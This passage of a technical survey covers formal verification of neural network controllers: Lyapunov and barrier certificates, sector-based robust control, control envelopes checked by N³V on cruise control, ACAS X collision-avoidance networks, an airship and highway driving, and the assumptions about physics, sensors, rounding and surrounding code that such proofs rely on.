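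*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the check by making V a ReLU network and listing all the regions on which V is affine. Except at the origin, V is positive on a region if it is positive at the region's corners. The gradient of V is constant on each region, so V's rate of change there is a weighted sum of the plant's equations, and the program has to bound only those equations. The next table compares the time Hyperlyve needed with the times for Fossil and LyZNet, which use the general solver dReal, and for a two-stage method based on α,β-CROWN.

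| System | State variables | Neurons in the controller | Neurons in V (Hyperlyve) | Hyperlyve | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 12 | 16 | 11 s | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s |
| Arm with two joints | 4 | 256 | 42 | 3,194 s | over 1 h | over 1 h | error |
| Lorenz system | 3 | no controller | 48 | 43 s | over 1 h | 251 s | 425 s |
| Epidemic model | 5 | no controller | 24 | 10 s | 112 s | not run | not run |
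| Epidemic model | 10 | no controller | 24 | 77 s | over 1 h | not run | not run |

The ten-variable result does not involve a neural controller. The largest system with one has four state variables and took 53 minutes, for joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target. The times are averages over successful runs only, and the tools use different kinds of V.

Hyperlyve leaves out a much smaller neighbourhood of the origin than its rivals, with a radius of 10⁻⁶ compared with about 10⁻⁴ for Fossil and 10⁻² for LyZNet. Its claim about the rest of the box is too strong, however. Yarbrough and colleagues conclude that the system converges from everywhere in the box they check, but none of their tests ensures that trajectories stay in it. One of their systems is

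x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂

on the square from −10 to 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it turns back. The trajectory does converge in the end, but a check inside the square cannot show this. What the check supports is convergence, up to the excluded neighbourhood, from states whose V is below its lowest value on the edge of the box.

Progress since the 2023 survey has therefore mainly been in speed and network size. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) likewise reports verifying much larger networks than general solvers could handle. The number of state variables has grown less. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers systems with random disturbances, reports a limit of five. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) verifies six systems on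 a graphics processor but notes that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

Henzinger and colleagues explain this growth with a uniform grid, whose number of cells multiplies with every added dimension, as it does for a network's inputs. Splitting boxes only where necessary slows the growth but does not stop it, so the team checks the certificate only near the current state, while the machine runs. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so the worst case is probably intractable here too.

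### Bounding the activations by sectors

Robust control, the branch of control theory that proves stability for a whole family of systems at once, can be used to verify a controller without dividing the state space. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2021), in *Stability Analysis Using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply it by treating each neuron as a partly unknown component. They assume only that each neuron's graph lies between two straight lines through the origin, a constraint called a sector.

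For x between −4 and 4, w = tanh(x) lies between 0.249x and x. An equivalent statement is that

(w − 0.249x)(x − w) ≥ 0

In the tanh example, the change in V = x² over one round is

(1.2x − w)² − x² = 0.44x² − 2.4xw + w²

Adding twice the product above, which is never negative, can only increase this expression. The sum is

−0.058x² + 0.098xw − w²

which is negative unless x and w are both 0, because 0.098² is less than 4 × 0.058. V therefore falls for every x between −4 and 4 except 0, and since V = x², the state stays in the range where the sector is valid. Three coefficients settle the question for infinitely many states, and the equilibrium causes no difficulty.

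In general, V is a quadratic function xᵀPx with an unknown matrix P, and each neuron's inequality gets its own unknown factor, which was 2 in the example. The requirement that the sum be negative becomes a matrix inequality. A solver then searches for P and all the factors together by solving a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex optimisation problem. With 10 state variables and 100 neurons, the matrix has 110 rows and there are 155 unknowns. The amount of computation grows polynomially with the numbers of state variables and neurons, whereas the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In practice the computation still grows steeply, and Li and colleagues object that semidefinite solvers make little use of graphics processors.

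The price is that the proof covers every function in the sector, including many that the network does not compute. For example, the controller

u = −(max(0, x) − max(0, −x))

is simply u = −x, so the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u becomes x⁺ = 0.2x, which converges quickly. The sector for each ReLU contains all slopes from 0 to 1. It therefore also allows both neurons to return 0 at the same time, in which case x⁺ = 1.2x and the state grows. The matrix inequality has no solution, although the loop is stable. In a larger network, every neuron adds some slack of this kind.

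The plant has to fit the same format. A linear plant does, and so does a pendulum, because its sin θ term lies in the sector from 0.63θ to θ for angles up to 90 degrees. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) reduced the conservatism with sum-of-squares programming, which allows polynomial Lyapunov functions and can describe a ReLU exactly with polynomial conditions, but makes the optimisation problem larger.

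The format makes it easy to include uncertainty about the machine. If the motor delivers between 90 and 110 per cent of the commanded action, the sector becomes 10 per cent wider at each end, and the guaranteed range in the tanh example shrinks from about 5 to about 4.5. Parts with memory, such as a delay or a slow motor, need an integral quadratic constraint, a similar inequality summed over time. For instance, a component that never outputs more energy than it receives satisfies Σw² ≤ Σz², where z is its input and w its output.

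Programs that split boxes can also handle disturbances. In a theorem by Li and colleagues, the disturbance d is an extra input, and the program checks that the next state x⁺ satisfies V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(d), where ψ(d) bounds the disturbance's effect. The program must also confirm that x⁺ stays in the box. If both conditions hold and ψ(d) never exceeds κρ, the states in the box with V ≤ ρ form an invariant set, because (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ.

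### Certificates compared with envelopes

| | Control envelope | Lyapunov or barrier certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Exists before the network | The rule and its safety proof | Only the general theorem |
| What the engineer must know | A safe rule and its invariant | The equations of motion |
| What the program checks | The network alone | Network, plant and certificate together |
| After retraining | Repeat the network query | Repeat the closed-loop check, perhaps with a new certificate |

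A certificate is proved for one closed loop, but it can still hold after small changes to that loop. If retraining turns the tanh controller into u = −0.8 tanh(x), V = x² still works, although the range shrinks from 5 to 4. Confirming this requires running the check again. If the old V fails, a new search is needed, and if that search fails, the controller may still be stable.

The advantage of a certificate is that nobody needs to know a safe rule in advance. In the experiments with Hyperlyve, the program found V by training, given only the arm's equations of motion and a trained controller. To build an envelope for the same arm, a person or a synthesis program would first need to work out a rule.

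Control barrier functions combine features of both. They require only that at least one available action in each state satisfies the barrier inequality, so a program can check h before any network exists. The inequality then determines which actions are permitted, as an envelope does. For the following car with h = 10p − v² and α = 4, the inequality permits any braking from 0 to 5 m/s² at a gap of 45 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s. The envelope with T = 0.5 requires braking of more than 2.42 m/s² in the same state because it accounts for the delay.

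## Measured results on cars, aircraft and an airship

Proved envelopes exist for few machines. The published tests of VerSAILLE cover four tasks: following a car, avoiding another aircraft, steering an airship through gusts and driving on a highway. In each test, the researchers derived a condition from an envelope proved in dL and used N³V, the tool that implements Mosaic, to search a network for violations of that condition. Teuber and colleagues ran the first three on a laptop processor. Their running times are single measurements because they lacked the computing resources to repeat the experiments.

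### Cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The small network has two layers of 64 neurons and the large one has four. The check covered gaps of up to 100 metres and relative speeds of up to 200 m/s in either direction, with decisions at least every 0.1 seconds. It assumed maximum braking of 100 m/s², which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than any road car can achieve.

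The table shows how many seconds N³V took on these two networks and a retrained version of the large one, depending on how closely its straight-line bounds fit the nonlinear conditions.

| Linear enclosure | Small network | Large network | Large network, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 228 | 277 |
| Coarse | 47 | 87 | 124 |
| Finer | 53 | 300 | 70 |
| Finest | 92 | 139 | 102 |

Using the coarse enclosure was always faster than using none, but no setting was best for all three networks. A finer enclosure can rule out more false alarms but also produces more queries for the linear verifier, so an engineer with a new network would have to try several settings.

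The original large network produced unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues then trained it further, starting about 13 per cent of the practice runs inside the regions where its actions were unsafe. After two rounds of this, N³V certified the network everywhere in the range except at gaps below 8 centimetres with relative speeds between −2 and 0.1 m/s.

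The car might drift into this small region from a certified state, so a backup controller applies full braking there, since the envelope always permits full braking. Together, the network and the backup satisfy the condition throughout the range, and the guarantee holds indefinitely as long as the gap stays below 100 metres.

### The comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues also gave the cruise-control problem to four reachability tools from the 2022 edition of ARCH-COMP.

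| Tool | Settings tried | Share of states | Time (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | 711 | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | – | unknown |
| N³V | 1 | 100% | 124 | safe with no time limit |

The 0.009 per cent is a share of the states that N³V verified, and is roughly a box of 1 metre by 2 to 4 m/s. The horizon of 0.1 seconds is a single control round. If NNV took as long on every part of the range as it did on this one, covering the whole range for one round would take about three months.

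However, the tools were given different problems. N³V started from a proved invariant and a formula for the permitted actions, so it did not have to model the car's motion. Its time of 124 seconds excludes the human work of writing and proving the envelope. This makes no difference to a team that already has an envelope, but a team that has to develop one may spend far longer on it than any of the computations in the table took.

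Teuber and colleagues also chose the settings for all the tools. They tried 4 to 12 configurations of each competing tool, which is a reasonable effort, but the developers of those tools might have found better ones. Some closed-loop tools do well on ARCH-COMP's own cruise-control benchmark.

The extreme accelerations in the 2024 test probably made it harder for closed-loop tools. If a tool can establish only that the action lies between −100 and 100 m/s², its bounds on the relative speed widen by 10 m/s in each direction within one round, and its bounds on the gap by half a metre. With limits of ±5 m/s², the bounds would widen by only a twentieth as much.

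It is also unclear whether all the tools analysed the same network. According to the written description, the closed-loop tools analysed the original large network, whereas N³V's 124 seconds and "safe" verdict are for the retrained one. Both networks have 256 neurons. But if the starting set overlapped with the original network's unsafe inputs, some trajectories may really have led to a crash, in which case no sound tool could have proved safety for much longer than NNV did.

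In a second, more informative experiment, Teuber and colleagues tried to use NNV to prove that no trajectory leaves the invariant within one round, which would give a guarantee without a time limit. NNV needs sets with flat sides, so they approximated the curved edge of the invariant. A set larger than the invariant would make the proof impossible because it contains states from which even full braking fails, so they used a smaller set, cut into narrow strips.

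In one configuration, the strips were 25 centimetres wide and left out all speeds within 5 m/s of the invariant's edge, where unsafe actions are most likely. At a gap of 2.5 metres, for example, the invariant allows closing speeds of up to 22.4 m/s, but the analysis stopped at 17.4 m/s. For gaps between 2 and 3 metres, NNV then "verified" both the retrained network and the unsafe original.

This problem comes from the shape of the sets, so faster hardware would not solve it. But Teuber and colleagues ran the second experiment only with NNV, although they list CORA as able to handle nonlinear conditions. The two experiments support only the conclusion that checking a network against an invariant that has already been proved can be much easier than recomputing the motion. They do not rule out unlimited guarantees from closed-loop analysis, and Kresse and colleagues later obtained one for cruise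 control with a different kind of controller.

### Vertical collision avoidance

The aircraft test used existing networks from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), which imitate the vertical advice of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. There is one network for each possible previous piece of advice, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons, or 270 in total. The envelope and its invariant came from Jeannin and colleagues' earlier proof.

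Teuber and colleagues checked eight of these networks on encounters where the other aircraft flies level. The check covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and times of 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft come dangerously close.

| Previous advice | Result | Total time (h) | Regions with violations | First violation after (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
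| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 2 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 5 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 58 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 22 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 83 |
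| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 32 |

The number of regions does not measure how dangerous a network is, because regions can differ greatly in size. A network with 5,259 large regions could give bad advice more often than one with 49,428 tiny ones.

In five of the six published examples for level flight, the network reverses the direction of the previous advice. One aircraft had been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more when the network advised it to descend at the same rate. A near collision followed six seconds later.

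Such a reversal is dangerous because the aircraft uses up time changing direction. Suppose both aircraft are at the same height and the first is already climbing at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). If it keeps climbing, it is 150 feet higher after six seconds, well above the required 100 feet. If it reverses with a third of the acceleration of gravity, it needs about 4.7 seconds to reach the advised descent rate, and by then it is back at its original height. In the remaining 1.3 seconds it descends only 33 feet.

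Teuber and colleagues followed earlier work in excluding the advice "clear of conflict", which sets no limits on the aircraft's vertical speed. The two "safe" results therefore do not cover accidents caused by the system giving this advice too soon.

They also do not make the whole system safe. In flight, each piece of advice determines which network produces the next. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, the next advice comes from a network with 49,428 violating regions.

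When the other aircraft is also climbing or descending, even the two networks that passed can give dangerous advice. A non-exhaustive search found a near collision after the "do not climb" network advised a climb, and another after the "do not descend" network advised a descent. In these examples, Teuber and colleagues interpreted the advised vertical speed as relative to the other aircraft. If the advice means an absolute speed, these encounters might end differently. In their conference slides, they list six networks as unsafe and two as safe for level flight only.

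One earlier analysis of these aircraft networks proved an implementation safe in special cases, and another found unsafe advice in special cases. The second relied on approximations worked out by hand and identified individual unsafe states, whereas N³V lists every violating region for level flight.

Teuber and colleagues also argue that the older approximation could not have proved the "do not climb" network safe, because their own approximation produced false alarms until an exact check removed them. This argument is not conclusive, because the two approximations differ and a finer one might have been enough.

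### An airship in gusty wind

In the airship test, a network has to steer around obstacles while the wind changes unpredictably. Earlier work had modelled this task as a game between the pilot and the wind. Teuber and colleagues translated that result into an ordinary dL model, proved it safe, and trained a network for 1.4 million steps in random wind. The airship never crashed over 30,000 further test steps.

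N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space for obstacles with a circumference of 40 units. The analysis took 4.1 hours and confirmed violations in 72 regions. The solver had only 4 seconds for each exact check, so some of the other flagged regions may be harmless. The 72 confirmed regions alone therefore don't establish the claim that the controller is "provably unsafe" in large parts of the input space.

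The simulation missed these violations because the dangerous wind sequences are extremely rare when every gust is random. If a crash required ten gusts in a row from the worst tenth of the possible range, the probability of such a sequence starting at any given step would be one in ten billion. A test of 30,000 steps would then have about a three-in-a-million chance of including one.

Whether this makes the controller unacceptable depends on the wind. Crashes might be too rare to matter if real gusts were independent and uniformly random, but real gusts can persist, and the envelope has to protect the airship against any sequence of gusts within the assumed limits. The test run provides no evidence about such sequences.

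### Highway driving

The 2025 highway study by Prebet and colleagues found the same pattern. Their first network has two layers of 256 neurons, according to their presentation slides, making it almost twice as large as the aircraft networks. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs in ordinary traffic, but N³V found 14,917 regions with violations.

The simulated cars in front rarely braked hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn to respond. Prebet and colleagues therefore changed the training for a second network. They started 80 per cent of the runs inside the invariant and gave cars a 15 per cent chance of beginning an emergency stop in each control round. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a car that brakes hard, but it also failed the check.

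| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 512 | 32 |
| Other cars in the check | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Time to list all violations | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Regions with violations | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in usual traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes when the car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crash counts come from simulations that start at one representative state in each violating region. For the second network, 44 per cent of these simulations led to a crash in usual traffic and 79 per cent when the car in front braked hard. For the first network, the shares were 4 and 24 per cent. Every simulation starts where the network is known to choose an action outside the envelope, so these figures are not accident rates for normal driving.

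The counts also do not show that the second network is worse. When Prebet and colleagues started runs from sampled states within the invariant and made the car in front brake hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The checks differed too, as the second included more cars and assumed the car could always brake at 5 m/s², while the first allowed for weaker brakes.

In 181 of the second network's crashes in usual traffic and 40 of those with hard braking, the simulated car also crashed under full braking, which seemed to contradict the proof that braking keeps it safe. Prebet and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's coarse time steps. With finer steps, full braking prevented the crashes, but the car still crashed under the network's control in almost all of these cases, so the network's decisions were at fault there too. Braking would have prevented all 538 of the first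 network's crashes in usual traffic.

The condition derived from the envelope was still useful for the first network, because software can also check it during the drive. Prebet and colleagues replaced actions that failed the check either with a fallback action, here braking, or with a shield that picks the permitted action the network ranks highest. With either method, none of the 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car ended in a crash. In usual traffic, the shield kept the network's average driving score at 17.63, while the fallback lowered it to 16.72.

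### What the tests show about scale

Excluding the small cruise-control network, these studies cover 13 networks. N³V proved three of them safe: the retrained cruise controller outside its 8-centimetre region, and two aircraft networks for level flight. The largest of the three has 270 neurons. An exhaustive search was also possible for the 512-neuron highway network, but it did not prove that network safe.

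In 2024, Teuber and colleagues compared the 270 neurons in their work with about 100 in other work on properties of a whole input space and about 30 in related work on controllers with unlimited guarantees. Yarbrough and colleagues narrowed that lead in 2026, when they used a Lyapunov function to check a robot-arm controller with 256 neurons.

The number of neurons explains only part of the running time. The second highway network has 32 neurons and took 1.9 hours to check, whereas N³V verified each of the two safe aircraft networks, with 270 neurons, in about 20 minutes. The number of inputs is probably one reason, since the aircraft check varies three quantities, while every additional car on the highway adds a position and a speed. This fits Mosaic's worst-case analysis, in which running time is doubly exponential in the number of inputs.

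Prebet and colleagues kept the larger highway check manageable by also assuming that each car ahead of the first is faster than the one behind it. Without this assumption, the car directly in front might hit another car and stop more abruptly than its brakes allow.

The other reason is that listing every violation usually takes longer than proving that none exists. N³V took more than three and a half hours on each of the six unsafe aircraft networks, although it found the first violation within 2 to 83 minutes. A developer who needs only a yes or no answer could stop at the first violation. The cruise-control results are less clear, since the retrained network was slower to check than the original with the coarse enclosure but faster with the two finer ones.

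The code, models and logs for N³V are public, but there seems to be no independent replication yet. The main follow-up studies come from overlapping teams. Teuber and Platzer co-wrote the highway study with others, and *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the approach to controllers that calculate with limited precision.

Teuber and colleagues see the shortage of networks that are safe without a time limit as the main bottleneck for further case studies. Their results support this view, since ten of the 13 networks failed, including several that had no crashes in simulation. Only the cruise controller went from failing to passing, after training on its own violations, and it has just two inputs. The same procedure has not yet been tested on the aircraft or highway networks.

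## What the proof assumes about physics, sensors and software

Both highway networks completed 1,000 simulated runs without a crash and then failed the check. The reverse can also happen. A network can pass, and the car can still crash because the road, the sensors or the on-board computer differ from what the proof assumes. The kinds of verification share most of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Network-only verification | Reachability analysis | Control envelope | Lyapunov or barrier function |
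|---|---|---|---|---|
| The equations cover the real motion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The sensors report the true state, or stay within a stated error | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Other software passes on readings and commands correctly | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The running network computes the same function as the verified one | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The verification programs are correct | yes | yes | yes | yes |

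Network-only verification needs the fewest assumptions because it promises nothing about how the machine moves.

### Motion that the equations leave out

The envelope for the following car assumes that the front car keeps a constant speed. Suppose the follower is driving at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind a front car travelling at 10 m/s. If the front car keeps its speed, full braking at 5 m/s² leaves the follower 5 metres to spare. If the front car also brakes at 5 m/s², it stops after 10 metres. The follower then has 55 metres in which to stop but needs 90, so it hits the front car at almost 19 m/s. The safety theorem is still true, but it does not cover a front car that brakes.

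A broader model can cover such cases. Prebet and colleagues require that the two cars would still be at least a car length apart if both braked to a standstill. They assume that the front car brakes as hard as it can and the controlled car with its weakest guaranteed braking. In the example, where both cars brake at 5 m/s², the controlled car needs a gap of more than 80 metres plus a car length, even without counting its reaction time, compared with 40 metres under the constant-speed assumption. The broader proof applies to more traffic, but a network has to keep a larger distance to satisfy it.

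The model also includes assumptions about what each command does. In the highway study, the proof used the written specification's definition of braking as slowing down, but the simulator's default "brake" command could make the car speed up. The proof could not reveal this mismatch because it includes the specification, not the simulator. Prebet and colleagues found it when they examined the supplied controllers by hand.

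The simulator also always gave the network full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes, and it occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. Its acceleration settings are easy to get wrong. The software takes two numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration. If a user enters −5, 0, 5 instead, it spreads the commands between −5 and 0, so the "accelerate" command only makes the vehicle coast.

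Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct. They acknowledge that in other cases the model, rather than the simulator, can be wrong. A team without a written specification would have little basis for deciding which one is wrong. Even if the model and simulator match perfectly, real cars may behave differently.

### Measurement errors

Most of the proofs in the earlier sections assume the network receives the exact state. A real car estimates the gap from radar or camera data, always with some error. If the error has a known limit, the proof can assume the worst true state that fits the reading.

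For the following car with B = 5 and T = 0.5, coasting at a closing speed of 20 m/s is safe above 50 metres. Suppose the measured gap can be wrong by 1 metre and the measured speed by 0.5 m/s. The true closing speed may then be 20.5 m/s. The car would cover 10.25 metres before the next decision and need another 42.03 metres to stop closing. With the extra metre for the gap, coasting is safe only if the measured gap is above 53.3 metres.

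When sensor readings are uncertain, the network reads the measured values but the monitor formula uses the true ones, so the verifier has to search over both. Each uncertain reading adds a variable to the query, which makes the search harder.

The proof fails if the sensor error can exceed the assumed limit. The crosswind proof of Daggitt and colleagues assumes an error of at most 0.25 and shows that the car stays within 3 units of the middle of the road. With an error of 0.5, the same calculation gives a bound of 3.75 units, so the next reading could be as high as 4.25. The verifier checked the network only for readings up to 3.25, so the induction fails after one step.

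Barrier functions can account for measurement error in a similar way. The designer strengthens the inequality so that it holds for every true state consistent with the sensor reading. If the error is too large, there may be no function that satisfies the stronger inequality.

### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis with uncertain states

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) handles measurement error in nonlinear systems with another form of reachability analysis, which works on a grid of states rather than following a set of states forwards. For each state on the grid, the program computes V, the smallest safety margin that the worst possible errors can cause before a time limit. If V is positive, a machine that starts in that state stays safe until then.

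Let l(x) be the present margin, such as the distance to the edge of a runway, with a value of zero or less once the aircraft has left it. At the time limit, V equals l. The program then works backwards in small steps:

V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V among the possible next states

The next state depends on the action, which depends on the estimate x + e. The program therefore accounts for every error e within the limits, along with disturbances such as wind. As the steps become infinitely small, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, which a solver approximates on the grid.

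For a simple controller, the program can calculate the worst error exactly. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the network's outputs over all estimates near x, and assume that any action between these bounds can occur. This assumption is pessimistic because the network may never output some of those actions.

In one test by Lin and colleagues, a simulated lunar rover drives in the dark at 1 m/s. The limits on its position error grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. The rover's network imitates a slower planning method. Bounding the network's outputs took about 30 minutes and computing V took 20 seconds, for a horizon of 5 seconds. From the results, they derived a rule that switches on the lights only when safety requires it. They also tested the slower planning method with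 10,000 random runs from each grid state, but these runs missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found.

They then compared the method with the closed-loop tool NNV on a simpler task with one obstacle and horizons of up to 2.5 seconds. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 to 3.2 times larger. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the new method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. Part of the difference arose because they ran NNV with a new box enclosing the states after every step, which lost the dependence between variables.

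The method uses a uniform grid, so it only works for systems with few variables. The solver approximates the equation between grid points, and a fully rigorous proof would need to bound this error too. Like most reachability guarantees, this one holds only up to the time limit.

### Camera images as input

Images are harder to model because no simple formula gives the image a camera will take in a given state. In Lin and colleagues' other test, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s on a runway that extends 10 metres to each side of the centre line. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. To avoid modelling the images, the analysis replaces the camera and network with the aircraft's true position and heading plus an error.

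Lin and colleagues set the limits on this error using test images from a flight simulator, widening them until they contained a chosen share of the observed errors. An aircraft that starts on the centre line provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the limits cover up to 99.68 per cent of the errors. At 99.7 per cent, the original steering formula fails, but the same formula with other constants passes.

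If the aircraft took ten images per second and the errors were independent, the remaining third of a per cent would mean a nearly one in two chance that at least one of the 200 images fell outside the limits. A single bad estimate would not necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover the run. Fog, glare or fresh paint could also cause errors that did not occur on any test image.

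Lin and colleagues argue that one can always choose error limits wide enough to cover every error met in operation. This is true, but wide limits may make safety impossible to prove, and test images cannot establish that the limits are wide enough. Robustness proofs for image networks cannot establish this either, because each covers only small changes to one image. Lin and colleagues leave more detailed camera models, such as networks that generate the image for a given state, to future work.

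### Rounding in the running network

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Suppose the last layer of a braking network adds 16,777,216 to the action and then subtracts it again. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, so a verifier proves the same properties as before. But single precision, a common 32-bit number format, can represent only even whole numbers just above 16,777,216. An action of 5 gives 16,777,221, which the computer rounds to 16,777,220, so the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5. At a gap of 41 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the envelope requires more than 4.47 m/s², and braking at 4 leads to a crash.

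*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed early on that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the errors arise in the computer that runs the network. The order of operations also affects the result, and parallel hardware may change that order from one run to the next. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1, but 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0.

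Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in the verifier's arithmetic but differently when run with a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier the researchers tested gave wrong results on these networks. To carry out such an attack, someone must manipulate the weights and know about the target computer.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined how much rounding matters for image classifiers when there is no attacker. Murray tested a certifier whose program has been proved correct. The certifier approves an image if the winning class leads by more than any change up to a set size could undo. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only when that size was between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual sizes of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched for a second image that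 would refute a certificate and found none.

He then added large numbers to the last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer. The digit classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these certificates were false. For the other two networks, manipulated the same way, the numbers were 204 and 370, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certified images. The certifier could not distinguish the manipulated networks from the originals because it analyses them only in real arithmetic.

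Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding can move the outputs for any input near the image and require a correspondingly larger lead. He checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the separate Python program that applies it has not been proved correct. The check takes milliseconds per image, and on most networks it rejected few images that the older method had certified. Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of digits after the point. Additions are then exact unless they overflow, so their order does not matter, and the rounding in multiplications has a known limit.

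For an ordinary controller, the rounding error is probably far smaller than its sensor errors. It can still matter at the edge of the invariant, where the car's envelope allows only a = 5 exactly, so an output of 4.999999 fails. The highway envelope avoids this by accepting a range of decelerations as full braking. Rounding affects a network that chooses among fixed commands only when two scores are almost equal.

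### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier may also contain mistakes, and its claimed proofs are harder to confirm than its counterexamples. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a verifier correct would be close to infeasible because mature verifiers are large libraries for several platforms. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a much simpler program can check.

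*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits. At each end of the tree is a list of numbers showing that the remaining linear conditions contradict each other. Take the small function from the section on network-only verification, y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and the claim that y ≤ 1. If the first neuron is active and the second is not, a counterexample would have to satisfy three conditions:

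y − x ≤ 0

x ≤ 1

−y < −1

Multiplying each line by 1 and adding the results gives 0 < 0, which is impossible, so the list for this case is (1, 1, 1). Finding such a list for a large network requires a linear solver, but checking it requires only multiplication and addition.

Producing a proof takes extra time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the work by replacing the network with a smaller one that allows at least the same outputs. One part of the proof shows that the smaller network has the property, and the other shows that its outputs include all those of the original. The method starts writing a proof only after a verifier has confirmed the property, and any verifier can be used for this step.

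The checker must also be reliable. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect it too. Even if Vehicle used the checker proved correct in Imandra, users would still have to trust the Vehicle compiler, which could mistakenly give the verifier and the proof assistant different conditions. Daggitt and colleagues consider this risk low because Vehicle's language is small. A checked proof would still describe the network in real arithmetic.

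### The code around the network

The ordinary software that connects the sensors, the network and the brakes can fail in ways that a model with real numbers does not show. For example, a Java program might store speeds in whole millimetres per second and test whether 2Bp > v². At a closing speed of 50 m/s, v² is 2.5 billion, but an ordinary Java integer can hold only about 2.147 billion. The value wraps round to about −1.79 billion, so the test succeeds even at a gap of 10 metres, when the car needs 250 metres.

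Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, developed a way to include such code in the safety proof. Their logic allows programs from different languages in one formula. In their example, a Java method controls a car that approaches a stop sign, and the formula has the familiar shape:

init → [(Java method ; plant)∗] safe

Each part keeps its own proof rules. KeY, a verification tool for Java, handles integer overflow and the values the method stores between calls, while KeYmaera X handles the motion. More rules connect the two, and the team proved all the rules sound in the proof assistant Isabelle. They also proved that, under the usual assumptions, reasoning about the combined system is no harder in principle than reasoning about its parts and the data they share.

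Earlier projects often translated the software into a hybrid program by hand, which loses structure and can introduce errors. The new logic avoids this step, but the controller in the example is a handwritten method. A system that also contains a network would need either a third logic for the network or a condition on the network's outputs that a network verifier has proved.

### Monitors and shields

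Software can also check some of the assumptions while the machine runs. A controller monitor, the formula that VerSAILLE gives to the network verifier, tests each action. A model monitor compares each change of state with the equations of motion.

Suppose the follower is 50 metres behind the car ahead, closing at 20 m/s, and brakes fully on a wet road that halves its braking power. After half a second, the model predicts a closing speed of 17.5 m/s, but the sensors measure 18.75, so the model monitor raises an alarm. Braking at 2.5 m/s², the follower now needs about 70 metres to bring the closing speed to zero and has only 40. The monitor has detected the false assumption, but too late to prevent the crash. A model monitor is more useful when a deviation appears while the car still has enough distance to brake.

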